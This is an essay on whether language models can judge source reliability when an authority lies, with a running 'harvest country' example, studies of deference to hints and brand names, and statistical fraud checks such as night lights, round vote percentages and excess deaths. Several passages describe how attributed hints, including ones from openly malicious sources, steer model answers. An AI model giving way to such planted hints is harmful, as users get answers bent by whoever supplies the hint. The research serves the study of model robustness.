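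In the harvest country, an authority's track record is useful only where people can see the outcome independently. If the ministry promises plenty of bread by winter and the shops are empty in January, shoppers know it was wrong. But if it forecasts a harvest of 10 million tonnes in spring and announces 10 million in autumn, its record is perfect only by its own figures, since it supplied both the forecast and the result.

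### How training could teach a model whom to trust

A model can learn about sources without anyone labelling them as reliable or unreliable. A medical journal and a tabloid would finish the same sentence differently, so a model that distinguishes kinds of author predicts text better. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* proposes that models group truthful authors together by features they share, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The paper calls this group's profile a truthful persona, and a model that has learned it can answer as a member of the group would.

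Researchers trained Alpaca, a chat model from 2023, on true answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, and tested it on others about unrelated facts. Its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers lowered the share to 10% according to the automatic judge, while training on ordinary trivia did not help. None of the training answers contained the facts needed for the test, so the training presumably changed which kind of author the model imitated.

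The researchers point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning that pattern rather than anything about truthful authors. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

An experiment with artificial arithmetic shows more clearly what the training text must contain. The researchers invented authors who wrote equations with four operation symbols, each with a true meaning and a false one. If a symbol's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, an honest author would usually give 5 for 3 and 2, where a dishonest one would give 1. Three authors used all four symbols, and later authors used only three of them. The researchers then examined what the model predicted these later authors would write with the fourth.

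In one version, two of the three original authors were truthful about nearly everything and the third about almost nothing. The model then predicted that a later author who had been truthful about three symbols would be truthful about the fourth. In the other version, each original author was truthful about only two symbols, with little overlap. The model then predicted that even the most truthful later author would get the fourth symbol wrong, because the most similar original author had got it wrong.

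The harvest country is closer to the second version. Its doctors, engineers and sports reporters may write accurately about their own subjects and still repeat the ministry's false figure of 10 million when they mention the harvest. A model that learned to imitate careful, professional authors would learn that figure from them.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a source's past reliability affects how much a model later learns from it. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training data included definitions linking these aliases to people, and each definition carried one of two random tags, which stood for two sources. In the first round of training, definitions with one tag always matched the questions and answers about the same alias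 elsewhere in the data, while definitions with the other tag never did.

In the second round, the model saw only new definitions, all of them correct. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent, and it grew with model size. For reasons that remain unexplained, when asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did even better if the definition had carried a completely new tag than if it had carried the reliable one.

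In this experiment, a reliable source was one whose statements fitted the rest of the data. This test is reasonable if the rest of the data is mostly true. In the harvest example, the ministry's figure fits the newspapers, the school essays and the adjusted flour statistics, while the émigré newspaper's figure fits almost nothing. A model that learned to judge reliability this way would give more weight to the ministry and less to the émigré newspaper. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could mislead models by appearing consistent in this way.

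Both papers date from 2023 and used small models, partly on toy data. They describe ways a model could learn to judge sources, but we need tests on real outlets to find out how well newer models do it.

### Reputation and reliability

Models have learned something about the reputations of famous newspapers. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models that can read images screenshots of six neutral news articles, changing only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked whether the source was credible and trustworthy. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, favoured "yes" over "no" by about 550 to 1 when the name was the New York Times, and "no" over "yes" by about 100 to 1 when it was the National Enquirer.

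The model's ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. With so few outlets, the true correlation could be much lower. The model also rated the Daily Mail as credible, although the website gives it a low rating. Of the seven models tested, the larger ones generally responded more strongly to the name, and their rankings came closer to the human ranking.

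Liao and Cao wrote a well-sourced version and a suspicious version of the same facts, and found that the newspaper's name affected models' judgments about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the evidence did. Models still judged a suspicious article credible when it appeared under a respected name. This is more worrying than the name's effect when the question was about the news source, where one would expect the name to matter.

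Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models take a news outlet's reputation into account when judging its claims. Using their Learn2Discern benchmark, they asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told it that a news outlet had given a particular answer and asked the question again. The outlet's answer was the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The study covered 13 models, 132 news outlets of differing popularity and reliability, and about 670,000 trials.

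Reliable outlets changed models' answers barely more than unreliable ones did, which suggests that models judge sources poorly. The correlation between an outlet's reliability and the size of the change was only 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When a model was given the same kind of claim from two outlets, the more reliable outlet changed the model's answer more in 51% or 52% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation with an outlet's popularity was higher, at 0.07, but still very weak.

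The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so the results may not apply to models released in 2026. But within the test, larger and newer models were no more sensitive to source reliability, although they were better at keeping correct answers and at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth. GPT-5 kept its correct answer 92% of the time when given a false one, the best result of any model, yet its correlation with reliability was 0.032, no better than average.

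A model's knowledge of a subject can make up for poor judgement of sources, but not when the model has no independent way of knowing the figure in question. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models made the best use of outside claims on the question sets where their own answers were already most accurate. The models were also much more accurate about the rich countries of the OECD than about others, so a closed country with few outside observers would probably be among the hardest cases.

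The test may be somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers assigned claims to outlets at random, so a respected newspaper was as likely as a fringe website to give a figure three times too high, and a careful reader might doubt such a figure from either. An outlet's general reliability may also be a poor guide to whether it has a particular statistic right. The test also leaves out the search for documents, which audits of chatbots with web search include. But the models were also poor at judging the claims themselves, so it is unlikely that they ignored the sources because they had better evidence.

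Asking a model to rate the source before answering raised the correlation with outside reliability scores to 0.089, about three times the overall figure but still close to zero. The correlation with the models' own ratings of the outlets was 0.46, so models given this instruction did act on their opinions of the outlets to some extent. Those opinions were only moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the outside scores.

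Source names have larger effects in some other tasks. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models as agents that search for products, hotels, papers to cite and other items on a user's behalf. When one item met one fewer requirement than another but came from a source the models favoured, and the better item came from a source they disfavoured, they chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. They almost never did so when the sources were swapped. Hiding the source weakened the preference. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that simple instructions often failed to override such preferences.

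A model that prefers well-known names would be more likely to accept an official falsehood. Almost everyone who writes about the country mentions its ministry of agriculture, while hardly anyone outside the émigré community has heard of the newspaper.

### Advice with a stated reliability

A model might do better if someone told it how reliable a source is. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They then repeated the questions with a hint that a source with 20%, 50% or 90% accuracy had chosen a particular option. That option was always wrong. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that changed to the wrong option when the hint was added.

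| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Switching to a source's answer can be reasonable even when that answer turns out to be wrong. Suppose a person answering a question with four options gives her own answer a 60% chance of being right and splits the rest evenly among the other three. A source then names one of those three. Assume that when the source is wrong, it picks a wrong option at random. If it is right 90% of the time, the option it named becomes about 81% likely, and she should switch. If it is right 50% or 20% of the time, that option is only about 32% or 10% likely, and she should keep her own answer.

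By this standard, Gemma's behaviour looks the most sensible, although it switched to the wrong answer more often than any other model when the source was supposedly 90% reliable. Qwen's behaviour is hard to defend, because it gave a source that was usually right no more weight than one that was usually wrong. GPT-5.4's confidence may have been justified, or it may have mostly ignored the hint. Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure the models' confidence or say how much the models should have trusted the source. They also switched off extended reasoning where they could, so the models may behave differently in normal use.

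Models switched answers more often when a hint attributed the wrong option to a subject expert (41.1% of cases) than when it attributed that option to most people (12.5%). Nothing in the question supported the claim of expertise. An authority that decides who counts as an expert could exploit this.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models that reason before answering. They added a remark that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain option was correct. The professor had the most influence, but the friend and the dog had almost the same effect as each other. In one case, SmolLM3 wrote in its reasoning, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is."

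The researchers also told two of the models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, how accurate the source was. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its advice should change nothing. If a source is never right, the option it names must be wrong. Yet both models became considerably more likely to choose the named option with either kind of source. They did move away from an option when a hint ruled it out, so they could use negative information that was stated outright.

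Advice from an openly malicious source still had some influence, and warnings not to trust a quoted text reduced its effect without removing it. Guo and colleagues suggest that post-training could cause this by rewarding models for following hints. In a small artificial experiment, they rewarded a model equally for following an informative source and a useless one, and it became much more likely to follow the useless one too. They cannot say whether this happened to the three models because they lacked the necessary training records.

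These models have only about 2 to 3 billion parameters. Larger ones may resist better, as Claude and Gemma mostly did with the source that was right 20% of the time. If larger models share the weakness, a user who writes "the ministry always lies, and it says 10 million tonnes" could still push the model's answer towards 10 million.

### Where reliability scores come from

Researchers need to know which outlets are reliable before they can say that a model trusts the wrong ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a score that combines several existing sets of ratings, and Liao and Cao compared their results with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The people who produce such ratings also depend on an information environment when they assess news outlets.

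Ashkinaze and colleagues find it reassuring that the sets of ratings they used broadly agree with one another. Agreement makes it less likely that one rater's quirks determined the score, but it would be much weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate if the raters all relied on the same newspapers and official statistics.

Suppose raters in the harvest country score outlets by how often their figures match the official ones. The state newspapers get nearly full marks, and the émigré newspaper loses marks for every article about the harvest. Researchers who tested a model against these scores would conclude that it judged sources well if it believed the ministry. Using the scores in post-training would be worse, because it would teach the model to distrust the one newspaper with the right number.

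Raters outside the country do not face the same pressure, but they also lack information. They can see that the ministry punishes editors, which is a good reason to lower its score, but they have not measured the grain themselves. Ratings are better supported when raters can compare an outlet's past claims with outcomes that anyone can observe.

### Track records and careful liars

The best reply to the problem of circular ratings is that people can check many of a source's claims, such as tomorrow's weather, even if they can't check others, such as the size of the national harvest. If the source is nearly always right about the claims they can check, that seems to be a reason to believe the rest.

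Models already use a source's track record to judge claims that nobody can check. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models the records of two imaginary villagers who forecast the level of a river. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each villager then endorsed explanations that nobody could check, for example that a recurring fever came from conditions in the goat pens. Five of the six models rated these explanations 18 to 30 points higher out of 100 when the better forecaster endorsed them. The sixth, Llama 3.3, rated them about 3 points higher.

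The models gave the better forecaster little or no extra credit for spiritual explanations, such as that the fever came from the spirits of a burial ground. They also gave less credit to his natural explanations if he said that a river spirit had told him his forecasts. Even so, 18 to 30 points seems generous, since someone can predict a river very well without knowing anything about fevers.

A careful liar can exploit this generosity by being accurate wherever people can check. The ministry could publish honest weather reports, correct train times and true prices for seed, and lie only about the total harvest. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the ministry is honest about everything, a 20% chance that it is a careless liar, which gets 30% of its checkable claims wrong, and a 20% chance that it is a careful liar. The reader then checks 20 claims and finds them all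 correct. A careless liar would pass this test less than 0.1% of the time, so the reader can practically rule it out. The chance that the ministry is honest rises to 75%, and the chance that it is a careful liar to 25%.

A thousand more correct weather reports would not change these figures. An honest ministry and a careful liar would both publish them, so the reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two. The record has made the reader more confident in the harvest figure, but it has also raised the probability that the ministry is a careful liar.

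In a variation of their experiment that comes close to this case, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the definitions with one tag true 95% of the time and those with the other false 95% of the time. The model absorbed the mostly reliable tag's false definitions more than the mostly unreliable tag's true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions. The false 5% in that experiment were not chosen to deceive, but a ministry could reserve its 5% for the claims that matter most to it.

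The strategy depends on the liar predicting which claims people will be able to check. As in Goldman's eclipse example, a figure that nobody can test this year may become testable later, when a clerk emigrates with the ledgers or a new government opens the archives. Readers could then check the ministry's past harvest figures, which would tell them much more about the reliability of its present ones than any number of weather reports. Unannounced inspections in randomly chosen districts would have a similar effect, because the ministry could not know which local figures it had to report honestly.

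Such evidence often arrives too late for the people who needed it. If the archives stay closed for fifty years, the ministry's accurate weather reports will enter every training corpus long before its real harvest ledgers do. The ledgers may also reveal less about the current ministry than about its predecessors, because a new minister can start lying about harvests even if earlier ministers were honest about them.

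## Detecting a falsehood without access to the fact

A reader who can't decide whether to trust the ministry can still ask what else would have to be true if the harvest had been 10 million tonnes. That much grain needs land to grow on and wagons to carry it, and it should make bread cheaper. If the wagons stood idle and the price of bread rose, the figure is probably false, even though nobody has weighed the grain. If this indirect detection works, P4 holds only if "detect" is read narrowly as "verify". It also bears on P1, because some people in an untrustworthy information environment may be able to do it themselves.

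### Five ways to test the harvest figure

The simplest test is to compare the ministry's figures with one another. If it also publishes a table of provinces that adds up to 8.7 million tonnes, at least one number must be wrong, whatever the size of the harvest. China's investment figures for 2025 also appeared to conflict. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy Rightsizing 2025 Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025), a consultancy's report, notes that one official measure of investment fell by 8% in the third quarter compared with a year earlier, while in the official GDP accounts investment still added 0.9 percentage points to growth. Rhodium Group writes that this "makes no sense", but concedes that the two series measure different things. The conflict is therefore a reason for suspicion but does not prove that either series is false.

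A figure can also conflict with physical or accounting limits. If farmers sowed 3 million hectares and the country's best recorded yield is 2.3 tonnes per hectare, even matching that record would produce only 6.9 million tonnes. The harvest must also be consistent with how much grain is imported, used and stored. Suppose the country imports 2 million tonnes, and people, animals and next year's seed use 8 million. A harvest of 10 million would leave 4 million tonnes to store. If the country's granaries hold only 1.5 million, the ministry has to explain where the other 2.5 million went. A harvest of 6 million would leave no surplus. The ministry could reply that the surplus rotted or that the army has it, but somebody may be able to check those claims too.

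The third method is to look for traces that the liar does not control. Rail freight is a good trace if the railway keeps honest books and the transport ministry does not adjust them. Bread prices usually rise after a bad harvest, though they can also rise because the currency has lost value. Prices in street markets are more informative than those in state shops, which the state may fix. Foreign satellites can photograph the fields in summer, and the ministry cannot edit the pictures, but they show the area and health of a crop better than its weight.

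Officials use such traces as well. According to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Li Keqiang told the US ambassador in 2007 how he preferred to judge the economy of Liaoning province. Li was then the province's Communist Party secretary and later became China's premier. Econlife's *Validating China's Economic Growth* (2017) lists his three indicators as electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank lending.

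Invented numbers may also have statistical patterns that real ones lack. If 60 of 200 districts report exactly 105% of their grain quota, somebody probably worked backwards from the percentage, because weather and soil would not produce so many identical results.

Finally, a story can change over time. In October the ministry might say it is buying foreign grain for a strategic reserve, and in December that the grain is aid for a neighbour. It might also lower last year's harvest figure so that this year's looks like an improvement. But honest statisticians also revise their figures when late returns arrive, so a revision is suspicious mainly when it comes after awkward questions and without new data.

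### Night lights and reported growth

Growing economies usually produce more light at night, and satellites record it. VoxEU's *Measuring and mis-measuring Chinese growth* explains that this light is useful for checking official statistics because the errors in the satellite data are unrelated to the errors in the government's figures. Clouds and blurred images make night lights an imprecise measure of growth, but there is no reason to expect them to skew the measure in the government's favour.

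Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used night lights to look for exaggerated growth in autocracies. According to Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, the data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and rate each country's political freedom with an index from Freedom House, an American organisation. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, sets out the method, which fits an equation of roughly this form:

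ln(GDP) = a × ln(lights) + b × autocracy + c × autocracy × ln(lights) + country and year terms

Because the equation uses logarithms, it compares percentage changes. The country terms account for permanent differences, such as a national habit of leaving street lamps on, and the year terms account for changes that affect every country, such as a new satellite. The test is whether c is above zero, which would mean that the same growth in light goes with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies.

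Martinez found that it was above zero and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. A true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. This exaggeration is much smaller than the ministry's, which turned 6 million tonnes into 10 million, but it compounds. After 20 years, an economy that grew by 2% a year would be about 49% larger, while the official figures would show growth of about 70%.

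One objection is that autocracies may grow in ways that produce less light. An economy that expands by building dams and steelworks could add a lot to GDP without adding many street lamps. Martinez found that differences in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity or the competence of statistical offices could not account for the result. Autocracies and democracies may still differ in ways that these checks did not cover.

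The better reply is based on when and where the gap appears. In the earlier version, Martinez reports that it was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election. A preference for dams would not explain why the gap widens before elections. Among poor countries that initially qualified for a form of international aid, the gap appeared only after their income rose above the limit for receiving it. Until then, they had a reason to look poor. The gap also appeared in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely on the government's own information, but not in exports, imports or private consumption, which trading partners or household surveys can help check.

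Other objections concern the measurements. Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson (2025), in *Lost in Translation?*, criticise economists for misunderstanding how coarse the older satellite images are. In one example, estimates relating night lights to children's weight were about 1.5 times as large with the older data as with data from newer satellites. Martinez used the older data, which could affect the size of his estimate. But errors in the images would create a gap between autocracies and democracies only if the errors differed systematically between the two.

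The comparison also depends on democracies reporting their growth honestly. Chan, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports evidence that democracies overstate growth too, and that an overstatement of about 1% precedes a rise of about 0.5% in voters' support for the government. If so, the 35% is only the gap between autocracies' overstatement and democracies', and autocracies' full overstatement is larger.

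The method is much less conclusive about a single country. Martinez's earlier version lists China among the countries where reported growth most exceeds what the lights suggest. But Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used night lights to weight various Chinese indicators and found the result consistent with growth above the official rate. For 2025, China reported growth of 5.0%, matching its target of "about 5%", but an alternative calculation by a research institute at the Bank of Finland, quoted in Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026), puts the rate about 1 percentage point lower. These estimates use different methods and cover different years, so they need not contradict one another, but they leave it quite uncertain whether China overstates its growth.

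Outside checks may also discourage false reporting. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compares cities' ranks by reported GDP with their ranks by night light. A city that ranks much higher by GDP than by night light has probably exaggerated. Cities exaggerated less where social media carried articles about GDP with specific economic data, but not where the articles lacked such data. This is only a correlation, but it fits Martinez's finding that the gap was absent from the parts of GDP that outsiders can check.

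Each trace is useful for checking only some claims. Night lights, for example, would help little in checking the harvest itself, because a wheat field is dark at night whether the crop is good or bad.

### Round percentages in Russian elections

In *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014) looked for signs that officials had invented results in seven Russian federal elections between 2000 and 2012. Russia's election commission had published the results from each of about 95,000 polling stations on its website. The researchers suspected that an official who needed to report a good turnout would choose an attractive percentage, such as 85%, and then write down the number of ballots that produced it.

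A percentage counted as round if it was within 0.05 points of a whole number. For example, 682 ballots at a station with 974 registered voters give a turnout of 70.02%, which counts as round. By chance alone, about 10% of turnouts and about 10% of the winner's vote shares should be round, so about 19% of stations should have at least one round figure.

This estimate is too crude for stations of different sizes, so the researchers simulated each election 10,000 times. Each registered voter turned out with a probability equal to the station's reported turnout, and each ballot went to the winner with a probability equal to the winner's reported share. Even if officials had invented the reported figures, whole-number percentages would not be unusually common in the simulations. With 1,000 voters and a reported turnout of 60%, chance moves the simulated turnout by about 1.5 percentage points either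 way, which is enough to remove any excess of whole numbers.

In 2000 and 2003, the number of polling stations with round figures was within the range expected by chance. In every election from 2004 on, it was higher than in any of the 10,000 simulations. The excess was around 1,000 stations in most years and reached almost 2,000 in 2008. The extra stations clustered at whole percentages above about 70%, especially 75%, 80% and 85%, and results fell just above a whole number more often than just below it. One would expect this pattern from officials who had a target to reach.

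Kobak and colleagues considered several innocent explanations:

- Tired officials might round the ballot counts. But the official forms contain only counts, not percentages, and a round percentage usually requires a count that is not round. Leaving out stations with counts that ended in zero reduced the excess only slightly.
- Dividing small whole numbers produces some round percentages by itself. The simulations involved the same divisions, so they already allow for this.
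- Families may vote together, so voters are not independent. That would scatter results more widely and blur the peaks. Simulations with groups of up to ten voters produced no excess.

The same test found nothing unusual in elections in Spain, Germany and Poland. Within Russia, most of the excess came from 15 of the 83 regions, including Moscow. When the researchers left those regions out, the peaks almost disappeared.

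The Russian authorities maintained that all the results were genuine. Kobak and colleagues call their evidence irrefutable. That is a strong claim for a statistical argument, because a simulation can rule out chance but not a cause other than fraud that nobody has thought of. Still, it is hard to imagine such a cause that would make 85% more common than 84.6%, mainly in 15 regions and only from 2004.

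The test does not show how many votes were false or what the true result was, because some ballots at a dishonest station may be real, and a dishonest official may report a number that isn't round, such as 83.4%.

The case also counts against the stronger reading of P1. All the Russian data came from the authority whose results were in question, yet Shpilkin, who lived inside the information environment, in Moscow, found strong evidence of falsehood in it. The case does not refute the weaker reading, because the work took programming, statistics and patience, and most voters could not have done it.

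### Excess deaths and official COVID-19 counts

A government can undercount the deaths from an epidemic by recording another cause or by testing few people, but hiding the deaths themselves is harder. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, therefore compared official COVID-19 deaths with *excess deaths*, meaning deaths from all causes above the level normally expected. They collected figures for 103 countries and territories up to mid-2021.

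Karlinsky and Kobak estimated each country's expected deaths from its 2015 to 2019 figures, allowing for seasons and any steady trend. Monthly deaths in Russia had been falling by about 2,300 a year, so the expected figure for 2020 was about 7,000 a month below the five-year average. If they had used the plain average, they would have missed roughly 100,000 excess deaths in Russia over the 14 months they studied.

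They then divided the excess deaths by the official COVID-19 deaths to get an undercount ratio. A ratio of 1 means the two are equal.

| Country | Figures run to | Official COVID-19 deaths | Excess deaths | Undercount ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | June 2021 | 25,000 | 16,000 | 0.6 |
| Russia | April 2021 | 110,000 | 500,000 | 4.5 |
| Uzbekistan | March 2021 | 630 | 20,000 | 31 |
| Nicaragua | August 2020 | 140 | 7,000 | 51 |
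| Tajikistan | December 2020 | 90 | 9,000 | 100 |

Some of the excess deaths might have had other causes, such as overcrowded hospitals turning away patients with heart attacks. Karlinsky and Kobak reply that weekly deaths roughly doubled in Belgium's first wave, and official COVID-19 deaths accounted for nearly all of the increase. In the studies they cite, changes in murders, suicides and accidents were at most about 1% of normal yearly deaths. Lockdowns also suppressed influenza, which lowered normal deaths by an estimated 3% to 6%. Excess deaths would therefore underestimate COVID-19 deaths, which probably explains why Belgium's ratio of excess deaths to official COVID-19 deaths is below 1.

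Peru provides something close to a direct test, which few cases of indirect detection get. Until early June 2021, its ratio of excess deaths to official COVID-19 deaths was 2.7. The government then adopted a broader definition of a COVID-19 death and revised its past figures, and the ratio fell to 1.0. The correlation between weekly official deaths and weekly excess deaths also rose from 0.87 to 0.99. The excess deaths had therefore indicated roughly the right total before the government acknowledged it.

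A high ratio need not mean that anybody lied. *A comprehensive look at the COVID-19 pandemic death toll* (Simonsen and Viboud, 2021) points out that official counts depend on how much a country tests. *Using excess deaths and testing statistics to improve estimates of COVID-19 mortalities* reports 27,938 excess deaths in New York City between March and December 2020, compared with 19,694 confirmed COVID-19 deaths, a ratio of 1.4. Spain's ratio was about the same. Karlinsky and Kobak think that ratios like those of Tajikistan and Nicaragua strongly suggest deliberate underreporting. That is plausible, but the ratio measures only the size of the gap, so determining whether a lie or a shortage of tests caused it requires other evidence, such as how many tests the country carried out.

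Governments usually supplied both numbers in these comparisons. The method worked because they had not adjusted total deaths to match the COVID-19 count, perhaps because different offices kept the two records. It fails where no total is available. When Karlinsky and Kobak asked China's statistical office for monthly or weekly deaths, the office said it did not have them. India and Vietnam also supplied no data.

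### How much a warning sign is worth

Suppose a test of official statistics flags 80% of fabricated series and 10% of honest ones. Whether to believe a flag depends on how common fabrication is among the series tested. The table shows the results for 1,000 series.

| Share of series that are fabricated | Fabricated series flagged | Honest series flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
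| 20% | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 67% |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 14% |

The test is equally good in both rows. When only 2% of the series are fabricated, genuine series are so common that a 10% false-alarm rate produces 98 false alarms, compared with 16 correct flags. A journalist who treated every flag as proof would be wrong six times out of seven.

A fabricated series is eight times as likely to be flagged as an honest one, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. If a second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, two flags have a combined ratio of 64. If 2% of series are fabricated, the second flag raises the probability of fabrication from 14% to about 57%, and a third such flag raises it to about 91%. Freight records and street-market prices might come close to this independence, but two analyses of the same satellite images would not, since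 one bad image could cause errors in both.

Passing the test is also evidence that a series is genuine. If 20% of series are fabricated and the test catches 80% of fabrications, only about 5% of the series that pass are fabricated. But a careful ministry may be much better at avoiding detection than the forgers used to measure that 80% rate.

Running many tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. An analyst who applies 20 independent tests to an honest series, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, has an 88% chance of getting at least one flag. If she reports only the flagged test, the ministry looks guilty. A test's error rate may also be unknown. Some earlier election studies relied on Benford's law, a digit pattern found in many natural collections of numbers, but Kobak and colleagues note that critics attacked this use and that researchers now consider such results inconclusive.

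The Russian election result is much stronger evidence than a flag from the 80-and-10 test, because none of 10,000 simulations produced as large an excess by chance. If the Russian test flagged only one in 10,000 honest elections and 80% of fabricated ones, more than 99% of its flags would be correct even if only 2% of elections were fabricated. But the simulations measure only false alarms due to chance. The comparisons with Spain, Germany and Poland address other kinds of false alarm, and three countries are too few to establish a rate of one in 10,000.

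### Consistent lies and liars who adapt

Most of these methods show that something is wrong without showing what is true. Excess deaths are an exception, because they measure nearly the same quantity as the official count. For the harvest, combining several rough indicators could narrow the range of plausible figures. If sown area and yield rule out anything above 6.9 million tonnes, and freight records suggest between 5 and 7 million, a reader would have good reason to reject 10 million but not to choose 6 million over 5.5 million.

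All the methods fail if the lie is consistent and the authority controls every trace. The ministry would have to adjust the figures for sown area, yields, freight, flour production and granary stocks so that they agreed, and keep foreign satellites and grain traders from contradicting them. Each adjustment adds more clerks who know about it and more figures that have to match. But fear can keep the clerks quiet. Martinez mentions that the Soviet state executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked their results.

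Some lies are much easier to maintain than others. A private conversation between two ministers may leave no trace beyond their own memories, so no other evidence would contradict a false account of it. Indirect detection is much better suited to claims about harvests, deaths and economic growth, because these affect many people and leave records in many places.

A liar who knows the test can also adapt. Kobak and colleagues describe the excess of round percentages as an effect "unforeseen by the forgers". After they published this finding, an election official could avoid the excess by adding a small random number to each target, so that one station reported 83.4% and the next 86.1%. But adding false ballots for the winner still raises both the turnout and the winner's share, and another test checks for an unusually strong correlation between the two. To pass both tests, the forger would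 have to add fewer false ballots or hide them in a more complicated way, which would make the fraud less effective or harder to carry out.

Liars can adapt to these tests more easily in future lies than in past ones. Researchers had already downloaded the results for 2000 to 2012, so no official could make them less round afterward. An authority's safest response is to publish less, as with the missing death figures. If a ministry released only a national total, with no provinces, districts or yields, there would be little to test.

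### Claims that a machine can check

Claims about mathematics and computer code, unlike claims about harvests, can be checked without relying on anyone's report. Suppose the ministry decreed that 1,000,001 is a prime number, and every textbook repeated it. Anyone could still refute this by multiplying 101 by 9,901, regardless of the ministry's reputation.

The same applies to long proofs written in a formal language. A proof checker such as Lean accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof. This is verification, so P4 does not apply, and a model that learned from false textbooks could still produce a correct proof and use the checker to confirm that it was correct.

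This also gives AI companies post-training feedback that doesn't depend on human opinion. A program can reward a model for each proof the checker accepts or each piece of code that passes its tests, but no program can check an answer about the harvest this way.

A proof checker's guarantee covers only the formal statement it is given. A translator may mistakenly turn an interesting theorem into a trivially true formal statement, and the checker will still accept its proof. Testing code has a similar limit. A sorting program that handles a thousand test lists correctly may fail on the next one, although a machine-checked proof about the program could rule that out.

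A correct calculation can also start from false data. A machine can confirm that the provincial figures add up to exactly 10 million tonnes, and a proof can show that the program adding them has no errors, but neither tests whether the provinces reported what they harvested.

### What language models can add

Language models can read far more documents than a person can, so they are a natural tool for finding contradictions between documents. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. Its system asks a model whether each document in a set supports a claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. The system reports a conflict if at least one document supports the claim and at least one contradicts it.

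The test contained 2,293 examples, of which 1,280 had a conflict. Some involved invented facts, such as false dates for the founding of the University of Warsaw. Others involved ambiguous questions or differences of opinion. Using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the system found 90% of the conflicts and raised a false alarm in about 2% of the examples that had no conflict. On matters of opinion, the false-alarm rate was about 16%, though this comes from only 79 examples.

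The system's true performance may be somewhat better. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of its roughly 150 errors and attributed 28 of them to wrong or outdated answers in the test. In 11 others, a document contradicted itself, for example by describing evidence that cats can read human emotions and then concluding that they cannot read minds.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common conflicts are. More than half the examples had a conflict, so 98% of the alarms were correct. With the same error rates, about 29% would be correct if only 1% of the claims in a collection had conflicting evidence, and about 93% if 25% did. False conflicts are also more likely in large collections, because one mislabelled document is enough to create one. If 95 newspapers all support a claim, and the model has an independent 1% chance of misreading each as a contradiction, the chance of at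 least one false contradiction is about 62%.

For the harvest, such a system could find the five sentences in the émigré newspaper that contradict the other 95. That would be useful, since a reader who sees only the most common answer may never learn that anyone disputes it. But the system would report the same conflict for "the harvest was 10 million tonnes" and "the harvest was 6 million tonnes", and would not identify which is false.

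Liu and colleagues' second measure is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged over an answer's claims. They treat a lower share as better. The ministry's figure would score 0.05 and the true figure 0.95. Training a model to lower this score could therefore teach it to side with the majority, although an answer that attributed each figure to its source would score better than either figure alone.

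Models often fail to mention conflicts when they write answers. Liu and colleagues gave three models 100 controversial questions along with documents that disagreed. In GPT-5.4 Mini's answers, 51% of the claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Instructions to give a balanced answer lowered this only to 50%. For Qwen3-32B, the share was 54% without such an instruction, 52% with one, and 56% with a stronger one. A model may therefore be able to find a contradiction when asked, and still write as if there were none. Liu and colleagues report that telling a model about the conflicts made its answers on TruthfulQA more truthful, though a better score there is little evidence about the harvest.

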